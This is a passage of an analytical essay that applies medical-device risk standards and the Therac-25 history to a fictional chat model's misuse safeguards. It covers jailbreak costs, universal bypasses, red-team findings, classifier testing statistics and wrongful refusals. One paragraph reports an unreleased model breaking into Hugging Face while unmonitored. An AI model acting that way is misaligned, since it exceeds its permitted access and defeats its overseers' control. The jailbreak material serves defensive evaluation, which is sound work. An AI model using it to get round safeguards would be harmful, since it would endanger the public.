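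The Johner Institute complains that manufacturers overlook the explanation next to this sentence, under which the assumption applies only to choosing a safety class. Practice seems to vary, since Medical Device HQ also warns that the initial P1 for software will make some risks unacceptable in risk evaluation until the manufacturer adds controls.

The current text is the 2006 first edition, as changed by its only amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group for the second edition had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another, so publication might not come until 2029. An earlier draft kept the sentence about probability.

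The convention is severe when applied to Wren. A pump maker can assume that the program fails and still rely on the clamp, but Wren's refusal training, its classifier and the system that flags suspicious accounts are all software. If the company assumed that all of them failed, the only protection left would be the staff who close accounts, and they depend on the software to identify which ones to investigate.

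### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 accidents show what can happen when a manufacturer assumes that its software will almost never fail. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history of this radiation therapy machine from lawsuits and regulators' files.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the full beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient would receive a massive overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

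AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree in March 1983. It reasoned that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained from the analysis. The tree did include computer failures, but apparently only those caused by hardware. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number in its report.

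Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators often had to, and did this four times before the machine shut down. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

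AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It improved that part of the design and told hospitals that its analysis showed the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". More overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton accident too.

A later accident, at Yakima in Washington State, shows why a failure rate would have been of little use in estimating the risk. During setup, the program ran the same routine hundreds of times and added one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. Because the counter could not go above 255, it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment, while the turntable was in the wrong position, and the full beam came on. No part had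 worn out, and the machine would have done the same thing every time those conditions coincided.

The Therac-20 contained one of the Therac-25's software errors, but the error injured nobody because the Therac-20 still had hardware interlocks. AECL eventually added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25, including a circuit that cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. An FDA official wrote afterwards that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

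AECL also repeated its safety analysis. This time it treated any combination of software faults as a single event, and it did not count on other software to stop a problem that software had started. Leveson and Turner consider this approach reasonable and conservative. They are more critical of AECL's use of one generic failure rate for all software events, which they compare to assigning the same rate to every possible failure of a car.

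The rule about credit would be useful for Wren. If a disguised request has already got past the refusal training, the company should not count on the classifier to stop it without evidence that the two fail for different reasons. Hardware offers less help because Wren has no obvious equivalent of a mechanical interlock. Even in other industries, such protection has become less independent. In 2017, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

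### How the FDA treats attackers

The operator at Yakima pressed the button at the wrong moment by accident, but an attacker would look for that moment. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) contains the FDA's advice to manufacturers on deliberate attacks, including what they should submit before a device goes on sale. The agency issued this version on 3 February 2026 to replace one from June 2025. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the update added no new technical requirements.

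The FDA considers it impossible to quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling. It therefore recommends a security risk assessment that is separate from, but connected to, the ISO 14971 safety assessment. In the security assessment, manufacturers rate exploitability, meaning how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness. They can assume the worst case and add controls to match, or justify a lower rating that accounts for the device's whole life. The FDA expects attackers to improve over that time, so if a professional tester can break in before the device goes on sale, criminals will probably find it easier to do the same later. The agency also advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary already controls the hospital's network.

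The FDA separates security risk management from safety risk management because the possible harms and the factors to assess may differ. It asks manufacturers to explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment. An earlier draft of the new IEC 62304 also distinguished security risk management from the rest, and the Johner Institute objected that manufacturers might conclude they needed a second risk management system.

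The 2016 postmarket guidance still applies to weaknesses discovered after sale, and it is less categorical about probability. The FDA accepts that a manufacturer without data may use a reasonable worst-case estimate or set the probability to one, but it prefers a scoring system such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, whose score is based on factors such as whether an attacker needs physical access, how complex the attack is, and whether working attack code is already circulating. The manufacturer can then plot exploitability against severity on a matrix, which has the same weaknesses as any other risk matrix.

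Even if the result is unclear, the manufacturer has to decide whether the residual risk of patient harm is controlled (acceptably low) or uncontrolled. One of the FDA's examples of controlled risk is a device with an open, unused communication port. A design feature prevents anyone from installing software through the port remotely, so an attacker would need to reach the device in person. The manufacturer can close the port in a routine update without reporting the change as a correction.

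Manufacturers must report uncontrolled risks to the agency. The FDA does not intend to enforce this requirement, however, if all of the following are true:

- There are no known deaths or serious adverse events associated with the weakness.
- Within 30 days of learning about it, the manufacturer has informed customers, identified interim measures they can take, and made a plan to fix it.
- Within 60 days, it has fixed the weakness, validated the change and distributed the fix.
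- It actively participates in an organisation through which companies share information about such weaknesses.

It makes sense to rate exploitability for Wren, because a jailbreak that takes an expert a week is less worrying than a paragraph that anyone can copy from a website. The timetable fits less well. A hospital warned about its pumps can disconnect them from the network, but the people Wren's attackers might injure could not act on a warning, and announcing a jailbreak could help others to use it. The company also runs Wren on its own computers and can fix it for everyone at once, so 60 days would be very slow.

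A rating of "highly exploitable" also gives the company no estimate of how many people will succeed. The company cannot add such ratings together or use them to compare a better classifier with better refusal training. It needs numbers to do that, even if it has to guess some of them.

### Wren's risk in numbers

Suppose the company makes these guesses, all of them invented here:

- People make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get the dangerous answer.
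- Refusal training misses 20% of attempts.
- The classifier misses 2%.
- One hazardous situation in 500 leads to harm.

An attempt means everything one person does to get the answer, including rewording the request. The two miss rates depend heavily on which attacks the company's testers try. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that account monitoring never stops anyone in time. The expected number of harms in a year is then the number of attempts that year × P1 × P2, where P2 is 1/500.

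| Assumption about the safeguards | P1 for each attempt | Hazardous situations a year | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 | 4 | 0.008 |
| Every attempt that passes the classifier also passes refusal training | 0.02 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 10% of attackers share a bypass that defeats both, and the safeguards are otherwise independent | 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.004) = 0.1036 | About 104 | About 0.21 |

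The company would expect one harm in 125 years if the safeguards fail independently, one in 25 years if their failures overlap completely, and one in about five years if there is a shared bypass.

With complete overlap, each safeguard has the same miss rate as before. The risk is five times greater only because the requests that fool the classifier also fool the refusal training. Such overlap is quite plausible, since a good disguise might work on both. If the company knows the two miss rates but not the overlap, it can say only that between 0 and 20 attempts in 1,000 will succeed.

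The shared bypass raises the classifier's miss rate to 11.8% of all attempts, but the company would still measure 2% if its testers had not discovered the bypass. It might then spend money on the wrong improvement. Halving the classifier's ordinary miss rate to 1% would halve the number of hazardous situations if the safeguards were independent, but with the bypass in circulation, the number would fall only from about 104 to about 102. If only four in every 1,000 attackers had the bypass, the risk would still be double the figure calculated for independent safeguards.

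The risk also depends on how quickly the company closes the bypass after learning of it. If that took 60 days, the company could expect about 17 hazardous situations in that time, compared with fewer than one without the bypass.

All of these figures depend on a P2 of 1 in 500, which nobody can check by testing Wren. If one expert thought 1 in 50 more realistic and another 1 in 5,000, the estimates would vary by a factor of about 2,600, from 0.0008 harms a year (with independent safeguards and the lower P2) to about two a year (with the shared bypass and the higher P2).

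Experience would narrow this range slowly, and the company would learn little from a few early years without harm. If harms occurred at random at the shared-bypass rate of 0.21 a year, there would still be about a one in three chance of five years without any.

### Published estimates of AI misuse risk

SaferAI, a research organisation, published two reports in December 2025 that attempt this kind of calculation for real risks. One, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, explains the method. The other, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

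Each of the nine models estimates a year's economic damage from four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The models do not use P1 and P2, but if the hazardous situation is that an attacker has obtained useful help from an AI model, the closest equivalent to P2 is the probability that the attack then succeeds. The researchers break this probability down into the steps of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

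The researchers used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to set a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if AI systems reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of cybersecurity skill. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Because this is slow, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its range and calculates the damage. This gives a distribution instead of a single figure.

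In seven of the nine models, AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline, but the uncertainty was considerable. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. They also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities. Their estimates were also less uncertain, which may only reflect overconfidence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

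If the same pattern held for Wren, the most doubtful input might be the 1,000 attempts a year, which looks like the least technical number on the list. Risk is also harder to estimate in biology than in cybercrime because there are so few cases to learn from. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the risk. They also describe work by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti, who start from a hypothetical test result, such as AI enabling 10 percentage points more science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Wren's company would have to answer a very similar question, and the answer would still depend on judgment.

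### Should the company use such numbers?

Leveson and Turner warn against relying on the numerical results of safety analyses, mainly because analysts leave out factors that are hard to quantify, and these may affect safety more than everything they include. AECL's fault tree is a clear example. Leveson and Turner also quote a British safety official, E.A. Ryder, who thought the numbers game in risk assessment "should only be played in private between consenting adults" because outsiders easily misinterpret the results. Someone who saw "0.008 harms a year" in Wren's file might well mistake it for a measurement.

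Murray, Barrett and colleagues reply that vague words are worse because nobody can prove them wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the real figures do not change, reviewers know they need to re-examine the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Numbers also help experts find exactly where they disagree.

The argument about feedback is convincing for cybercrime, which causes damage every year, but much weaker for a rare catastrophe, where the company could wait decades to find out whether an estimate was good.

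The argument about disagreement is stronger. Wren's company would still be guessing if it left out the numbers. If it calls the risk "low" because an attacker would have to defeat two good safeguards, it assumes that the safeguards fail more or less independently, and a reader may not notice the assumption. If it writes down 0.2 × 0.02, a reviewer can ask why it multiplied. The numbers also did not cause AECL's mistake of leaving out software errors. AECL could have made the same mistake without them, although the tiny probabilities probably made the analysis look more complete than it was.

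The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for showing that Wren is safe. It suggests that the company should look for shared bypasses before spending much on improving the classifier, and this would hold even if P2 were wrong by a factor of ten. The absolute figures are much less reliable. If the company records them, it should give the whole range, state the assumption behind each figure and say who supplied P2. It should not use 0.008 as its estimate unless it has evidence that the safeguards fail independently, and a low miss rate for each safeguard is not evidence of that.

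## Choosing safeguards and verifying that they work

The risk estimates for Wren, the fictional chat model, took its three safeguards as given, but ISO 14971 requires a device maker to consider better kinds of control first. The maker must then show that the controls it chose work.

### The order of preference

ISO calls the first of these steps risk control option analysis. It puts safe design first, then protective measures, then information for safety. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an excerpt from van Vroonhoven's account published by BSI, the British standards body, gives examples. Electrical equipment is safe by design if nobody can touch its live parts. Protective measures include covers, barriers, lead screens and alarms, and information for safety includes warnings, instructions and training.

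The order makes sense given what each control needs to work. A rounded edge needs nothing further, but a barrier has to stay in position, an alarm needs power and somebody near enough to hear it, and a warning needs a reader who follows it.

AI safeguards fit this order roughly as follows:

| Device option | Closest AI safeguards | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Removing dangerous material from the training data, or not offering a capability at all | The model lacks the capability, and users cannot restore it |
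| Protective measures | Refusal training, classifiers, account monitoring, vetting of users | The safeguard recognises an attempt in time |
| Information for safety | Usage policies and warnings | The user reads them and complies |

People who work on AI safeguards usually sort them differently. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from a research organisation on AI governance, uses three levels: model (filtering the training data, then further training), deployment (monitoring and access control) and governance (evaluations before release). A device maker would not count evaluations as a risk control, because measuring something, such as a pump's flow, does not change it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts safeguards by function in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). One category, capability limitation,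 means changing a model's weights or training so that it never has the dangerous knowledge. The Forum does not recommend a particular combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

Refusal training is the first control that is hard to classify. It is a protective measure, because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, and a control that leaves the hazard intact is protective wherever the developer installs it. This holds even though refusal training changes the model itself, as a design measure would, and GovAI puts it at the same level as data filtering. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to defeat the safeguards of leading systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes attacks that extracted forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable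 model with no safeguards.

Filtering the training data comes closer to safe design. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text on dual-use topics (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times better than existing methods applied after the main training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. The team therefore has to classify the control for the specific product it is selling, because the same filtered model might be close to safe by design without web access and much less so with a search engine attached.

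Withholding a capability altogether removes the hazard from the company's product, but somebody else may supply the same capability. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, partly to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited information. If they can, keeping a tool private protects people less than its developer may think. Offering the capability only to vetted users is a protective measure, because it works only if the vetting is sound and nobody steals an account.

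Account monitoring is like an alarm that may go off too late. Usage policies are information for safety. Wren's attacker will ignore them, but a warning that Wren can be wrong about medicines may help an honest user, and a written rule gives staff grounds for closing an account.

Under the device makers' order, a developer would consider filtering the training data before relying on a classifier. Filtering has the great advantage that it does not have to recognise disguised requests. But biologists need much of the same knowledge, and a company has to retrain the model to change its filter, whereas it can update a classifier soon after someone reports a new attack. Wren's company could reasonably say that removing all of biology is not feasible because it would ruin the product. It would have more trouble saying this about the one task it is worried about, since *Deep Ignorance* suggests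 that a model can lose a narrow area of knowledge and keep the rest. At the least, the company should record that it considered filtering and why it decided against it.

### In place and effective

After choosing its controls, the manufacturer has to verify that they are in place and that they reduce the risk. According to BSI, it can do the first check as part of design verification, which compares the product with its specification, and the second as part of design validation, which tests whether the product does what people need it to do.

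To check that Wren's classifier is in place, an engineer could send a harmless, marked request through every route into the model (the website, the app and the interface for other companies' software) and confirm that the classifier received each one. The engineer would also confirm that the running version is the one the company approved. These checks don't test whether the classifier can recognise an attack.

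A study of protein models shows how a control can pass the first check and fail the second. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences as chat models learn from text. The resulting models did worse on viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, and largely kept their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

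An inspector who searched the training data would confirm that the filter had been applied, and a quick test of the finished model would look encouraging. But developers typically release such models with open weights, which anyone can download and train further. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on sequences from the missing virus families, the models regained the lost performance. Even for the largest models, this cost about $80 in computing time. If the hazardous situation is that someone with the weights and the relevant data gets help with viruses, the filter does very little to prevent it.

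The study measured how well the models predicted features of proteins, which is not a direct measure of harm. It also tested different models from those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results can both be right. Together, they mean that no one can assume filtering will work on one model because it worked on another. This matters because, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes, developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

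A control can also work well but be missing from part of the product. For example, a classifier that performs very well in testing gives no protection in a partner's app that never calls it. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

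### AISI's five steps

In February 2025 AISI proposed a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the steps, and the full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers.

The developer starts by stating what its safeguards must achieve. It can derive this from its usage policy by turning "users may not use Wren for the task" into "the safeguards must prevent users from using Wren for the task". AISI also considers it valuable to name the attackers and any assumptions. Wren's company might specify one person with a biology degree, a few months to spare and no expert accomplice.

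Second, the developer lists its safeguards. AISI describes three kinds. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful output, access safeguards deny them that access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time. Wren's refusal training and classifier are system safeguards, closing an account is an access safeguard, and a procedure for fixing newly reported jailbreaks would be a maintenance safeguard. The process does not cover protecting the model against theft.

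The third step is to gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can come from red-teaming, in which people play the attacker, and from fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. Testers can attack the whole stack or one part at a time, but testing parts separately gives little evidence about whether they fail together. AISI wants outsiders either to produce some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has produced.

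Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that nobody has changed. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim it made at the start. AISI sees value in sharing this justification with third parties and publishing a version, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

The third step is what ISO 14971 calls verification of effectiveness. The five steps don't include a separate check that each safeguard is in place or that it creates no new risks, so a company following the device standard would have to add both checks. The requirement in the first step also needs a numerical threshold. No safeguard will prevent misuse every time, and if the requirement says only "prevent", a tester who gets through once in 1,000 tries cannot tell whether the company has failed.

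In 2025, AISI said it expected to update these resources. Its red-team publications up to late November 2026 include no revised edition, but *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) announces work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI does not intend to make them mandatory.

### What testers have found

Anthropic's classifiers are among the best-documented safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks what users send and another that checks the model's output as it is generated. Anthropic generated training examples from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. When a new threat emerges, developers can revise the constitution and generate more examples. Anthropic also trained the classifiers on large pools of harmless material to reduce false alarms.

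The first system judged replies in isolation, which left weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that reads each reply together with the conversation. Lightweight classifiers screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The system also uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The full system uses a fortieth of the compute of the paper's baseline classifier.

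Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, trying to get answers to eight target questions. No attack obtained answers to all eight that were comparable in detail to an undefended model's. This is strong evidence against a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. It does not rule out partial successes, because an attack that answered five of the eight questions, or all of them vaguely, would not have counted. Wren's attacker wants help with only one task, so a partial success might be enough.

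By December 2025, AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. For requests about biological misuse, they compared two leading models that came out six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the second. The first attack succeeded on 98% of requests and the second on 89%. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours.

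The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, which makes it sound like a trend across the industry. Other results in AISI's report are much less flattering:

- The model that took 5 hours to jailbreak for biological requests took 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request.
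- A model with open weights took 20 minutes, compared with 5 hours for a well-defended closed one.
- Between two recent models from different companies, the time differed about tenfold for the same kind of request.

A developer also can't count on a more capable model being more robust. AISI analysed results from a public competition to attack AI agents and found that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI believes the amount of work the developer had put into defences mattered most.

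These are AISI's latest published figures for expert time, and they may already overstate how strong the defences are. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of skilled human work may no longer be the right measure.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured the cost of jailbreaking a model in dollars instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, a looser test than Perez and Sharma's. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to defeat across every domain and $24 in cybersecurity alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates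 that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI calls its figures optimistic. They assume an attacker who puts in little effort and already has FAR.AI's toolkit. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks. Even so, the gap between $58 and $14,000 is far too large for the method to explain, and it means that an attacker refused by one model can switch to a less protected one.

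### What 750 tests without a miss can show

Suppose Wren's company retrains its classifier, which used to miss 2% of attempts, and the new version blocks all 750 requests in a test. The true miss rate is probably not zero. To find out how high it could plausibly be, call it *p* and assume that each test is an independent random draw from the attempts people really make. The probability of seeing no misses in *n* tests is then:

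(1 − p)ⁿ

If the miss rate *p* were 0.4%, the probability of 750 blocks in a row would be 0.996⁷⁵⁰, or just under 5%, and it would be lower for any higher miss rate. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.4%. This means that if a classifier's miss rate were actually 0.4% or more, the company would wrongly conclude from this test that it was lower at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this classifier's miss rate is below 0.4%.

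If no test results in a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so 750 tests give a limit of 0.4%. To support a miss rate below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 tests without a miss. A single miss in 750 tests would raise the upper limit to about 0.63%, and the company would need nearly 1,200 tests in all, with no further miss, to bring it back to 0.4%.

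The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of random draws. Suppose the testers wrote ten attacks and made 75 variations of each. If the classifier always treats variations of the same attack alike, the company has only ten independent results, and ten blocks out of ten support only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%. The attacks may also differ from the ones people really use. A November 2026 case study by AISI similarly found that the choice of attacks could make an evaluation of monitors misleading.

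Better sampling would not solve the problem, because attackers, unlike faulty valves, adapt. The requests the classifier receives therefore depend on what it blocked before. Suppose that one in 10,000 variations of a request gets through. A random test of 750 would have a 93% chance of finding none of these. An attacker whose program tries 30,000 variations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and could then use it repeatedly. The company's figure of 0.4% would be correct for random requests but almost meaningless for this attacker.

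Account monitoring helps here because someone who sends 30,000 suspicious requests is easy to notice. The number of attempts the classifier forces an attacker to make, and the attacker's resulting risk of detection, may matter more than the proportion of requests it blocks.

Measuring effort can capture that. Testers adapt freely, as an attacker would, and the company records how much time or money they spend before they get through. It no longer has to assume that it has a random sample of attacks, and it can compare the result with the effort it expects from the people it is worried about. If 950 of the 1,000 people who seriously try to misuse Wren each year would give up within seven hours, a bypass that takes seven hours to find leaves 50 who might succeed.

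AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025, gives a fuller version of this reasoning. It describes an example, developed with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, in which a hypothetical developer first estimates how much effort it takes to evade its safeguards. The developer then enters this estimate into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the safeguards would deter real misuse. The uplift model also requires evidence about the AI's dangerous capabilities and about who might misuse it, so testing the safeguards is not enough on its own.

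Effort has its own weaknesses as a measure, since it depends on who the testers are and what tools they have. When they fail, the company learns only that a bypass probably takes more effort than they made, and even that conclusion requires some assumptions. If successes came at random at a constant rate, more than 1,700 hours without a full universal jailbreak would support an average of at least 570 hours per jailbreak, but a single good idea can make the next attack much faster. The most serious weakness is that only the first attacker has to make the effort. If one of those 50 people posts the bypass online, the other 950 can use it within a few minutes.

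I doubt either number is enough on its own for Wren's company. A fixed set of 750 requests is easy to run and quickly shows whether an update has broken something, while adaptive testing gives better evidence about a determined attacker. The company should report both results separately and avoid calling the 0.4% an attacker's chance of success.

### Safeguards that create new risks

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a control introduces new risks or affects existing ones. For AI safeguards, the obvious new risk is wrongful refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request or a classifier blocks it.

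A wrongful refusal could occasionally injure someone. For example, a nurse asks Wren how to treat a patient who has swallowed a toxin, the classifier mistakes the question for an attack, and treatment starts late. The team should treat this like any other hazardous situation by estimating its risk and looking for a control, such as a reply that gives the number of a poison centre. Usually, though, a wrongful refusal only delays a student. That delay is a loss of benefit rather than harm as ISO 14971 defines it, and the company would count it when weighing Wren's benefits against the remaining risk. If the team combined injuries and lost benefits in one total, a large number of delayed students could outweigh a few injured patients, or the other way round.

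Perez and Sharma report that their system refused 0.05% of production traffic. If Wren handled a million exchanges a day and refused the same share, it would refuse 500 a day, or 182,500 a year. Even if each of the 1,000 serious attempts triggered ten refusals, about 19 out of 20 refusals would go to people who meant no harm.

A low average can also hide a serious problem for a small group. If virologists accounted for 0.1% of Wren's traffic and the classifier blocked half of their questions but none from other users, the overall rate would still be 0.05%. GovAI therefore has good reason to ask for shared benchmarks that include false-positive rates on harmless prompts and break down performance by category of biological risk.

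Wrongful refusals are much easier to measure than missed attacks. Most honest users don't adapt to the classifier, so the company can have specialists judge the refusals in a random sample of ordinary traffic and trust the results. It will therefore know fairly precisely how often its safeguard wrongly refuses requests, but only vaguely how well it stops attacks. Users will also complain about refusals, whereas nobody complains about an attack that succeeded. That pressure could easily lead a company to loosen a classifier too far, so it should repeat its adaptive tests whenever it reduces refusals.

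GovAI proposes trusted access for scientists, in which vetted researchers get a model with looser restrictions and the developer compensates with closer oversight. This would help the virologists, but this control also needs checking. An attacker who steals or borrows a researcher's account would face fewer safeguards than a member of the public, and the company's staff might take longer to become suspicious because they expect questions about dangerous viruses from that account.

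## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

After a company has tested its safeguards and re-estimated the risk, it still has to decide whether to release the product. ISO 14971 divides this decision into steps, and their order stops a manufacturer from using a strong argument too early.

### The order of the decisions

The manufacturer sets its acceptance criteria before it knows the test results. It may argue that the medical benefit outweighs a risk only if the risk fails those criteria and no further control is practicable. Finally, it judges the overall residual risk and tells users about significant remaining risks.

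Benefit comes late in this order because a pump maker can't justify leaving out an affordable clamp by saying that pumps save lives. A pump with the clamp would save just as many. The standard defines benefit narrowly, as a good effect on someone's health, patient care or public health. Its explanatory notes exclude business and economic advantages, so the maker's profit does not count.

Criteria need not be numerical. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. The company behind Wren, the fictional chat model, could adopt a similar rule that no single disguise may get past both the refusal training and the classifier. A disguise that got past both would break the rule however few attackers knew about it, so the company would not need to estimate a probability.

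### How far to reduce a risk

A manufacturer also needs a policy on when to stop improving a product. ISO 14971 allows manufacturers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a phrase from British safety law. Under ALARP, a company can stop when the next improvement would require money or effort far out of proportion to the reduction in risk.

The EU device regulation is stricter. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", which the regulation defines as reducing them as much as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio. The remaining risks must also be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient and compatible with a high level of protection.

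The qualification about benefit allows a manufacturer to reject a control that would do patients more harm than good. For example, the manufacturer could leave out a more sensitive clamp that would stop a few more overdoses but also interrupt a heart drug several times a day. Saving money would not by itself justify leaving out a harmless improvement. Cost may still matter indirectly, since patients can't benefit from a pump that no hospital can afford, but the manufacturer would have to show that the added cost would leave patients worse off.

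For Wren, the two rules could lead to different decisions. Suppose a second classifier would cost $3 million a year and cut the expected number of harms from 0.008 a year to 0.004. That is $750 million per harm prevented. If each harm meant one death, the company could reject the classifier under ALARP. If each meant an outbreak that killed 1,000 people, the classifier would cost $750,000 per life saved. US agencies typically consider roughly $10 million per life worth spending, so the company would have to add it. Under the EU rule, the company would instead compare the reduction in risk with what users would lose if the classifier blocked more of their legitimate questions.

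AI developers do sometimes accept expensive controls. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing required and made it mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was not monitoring it. A company that can afford this monitoring would find it hard to call a much cheaper classifier impracticable.

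### Wren and a limit of 0.01

Suppose Wren's company had set a limit of 0.01 harms a year for its biological hazard before it made any estimates. The estimate that assumes independent safeguards (0.008) is within the limit, but the estimates for complete overlap (0.04) and for a shared bypass (about 0.21) exceed it. The company could therefore pass or fail its own limit by choosing an assumption, so it should also have decided in advance which estimate to use. A cautious rule would be to use the highest estimate that its evidence has not ruled out.

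The limit also shows how much evidence the company needs. With 1,000 attempts a year, and one hazardous situation in 500 leading to harm, a limit of 0.01 allows five successful attempts a year, or a P1 of 0.005. If a fraction *f* of attackers have a shared bypass, and the safeguards otherwise fail independently, the requirement is:

f + (1 − f) × 0.004 ≤ 0.005

This means *f* can be at most about 0.001, so the company would have to show that no more than about one attacker in 1,000 has a shared bypass. Even with a representative sample of attackers, which nobody has, that would take about 3,000 attempts without finding a shared bypass.

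If the company can't show this, it has to look for more controls before it considers benefits. It should then count only the benefits that a stricter safeguard would remove, such as answers for biologists working on closely related questions. Help with homework doesn't count if the company could block the dangerous task more firmly and still offer that help. The company could keep many of the relevant benefits by giving vetted biologists a separate version, so the case for leaving the topic open to everyone looks weak. That case would look much stronger if the company were allowed to weigh all of Wren's uses against this one hazard.

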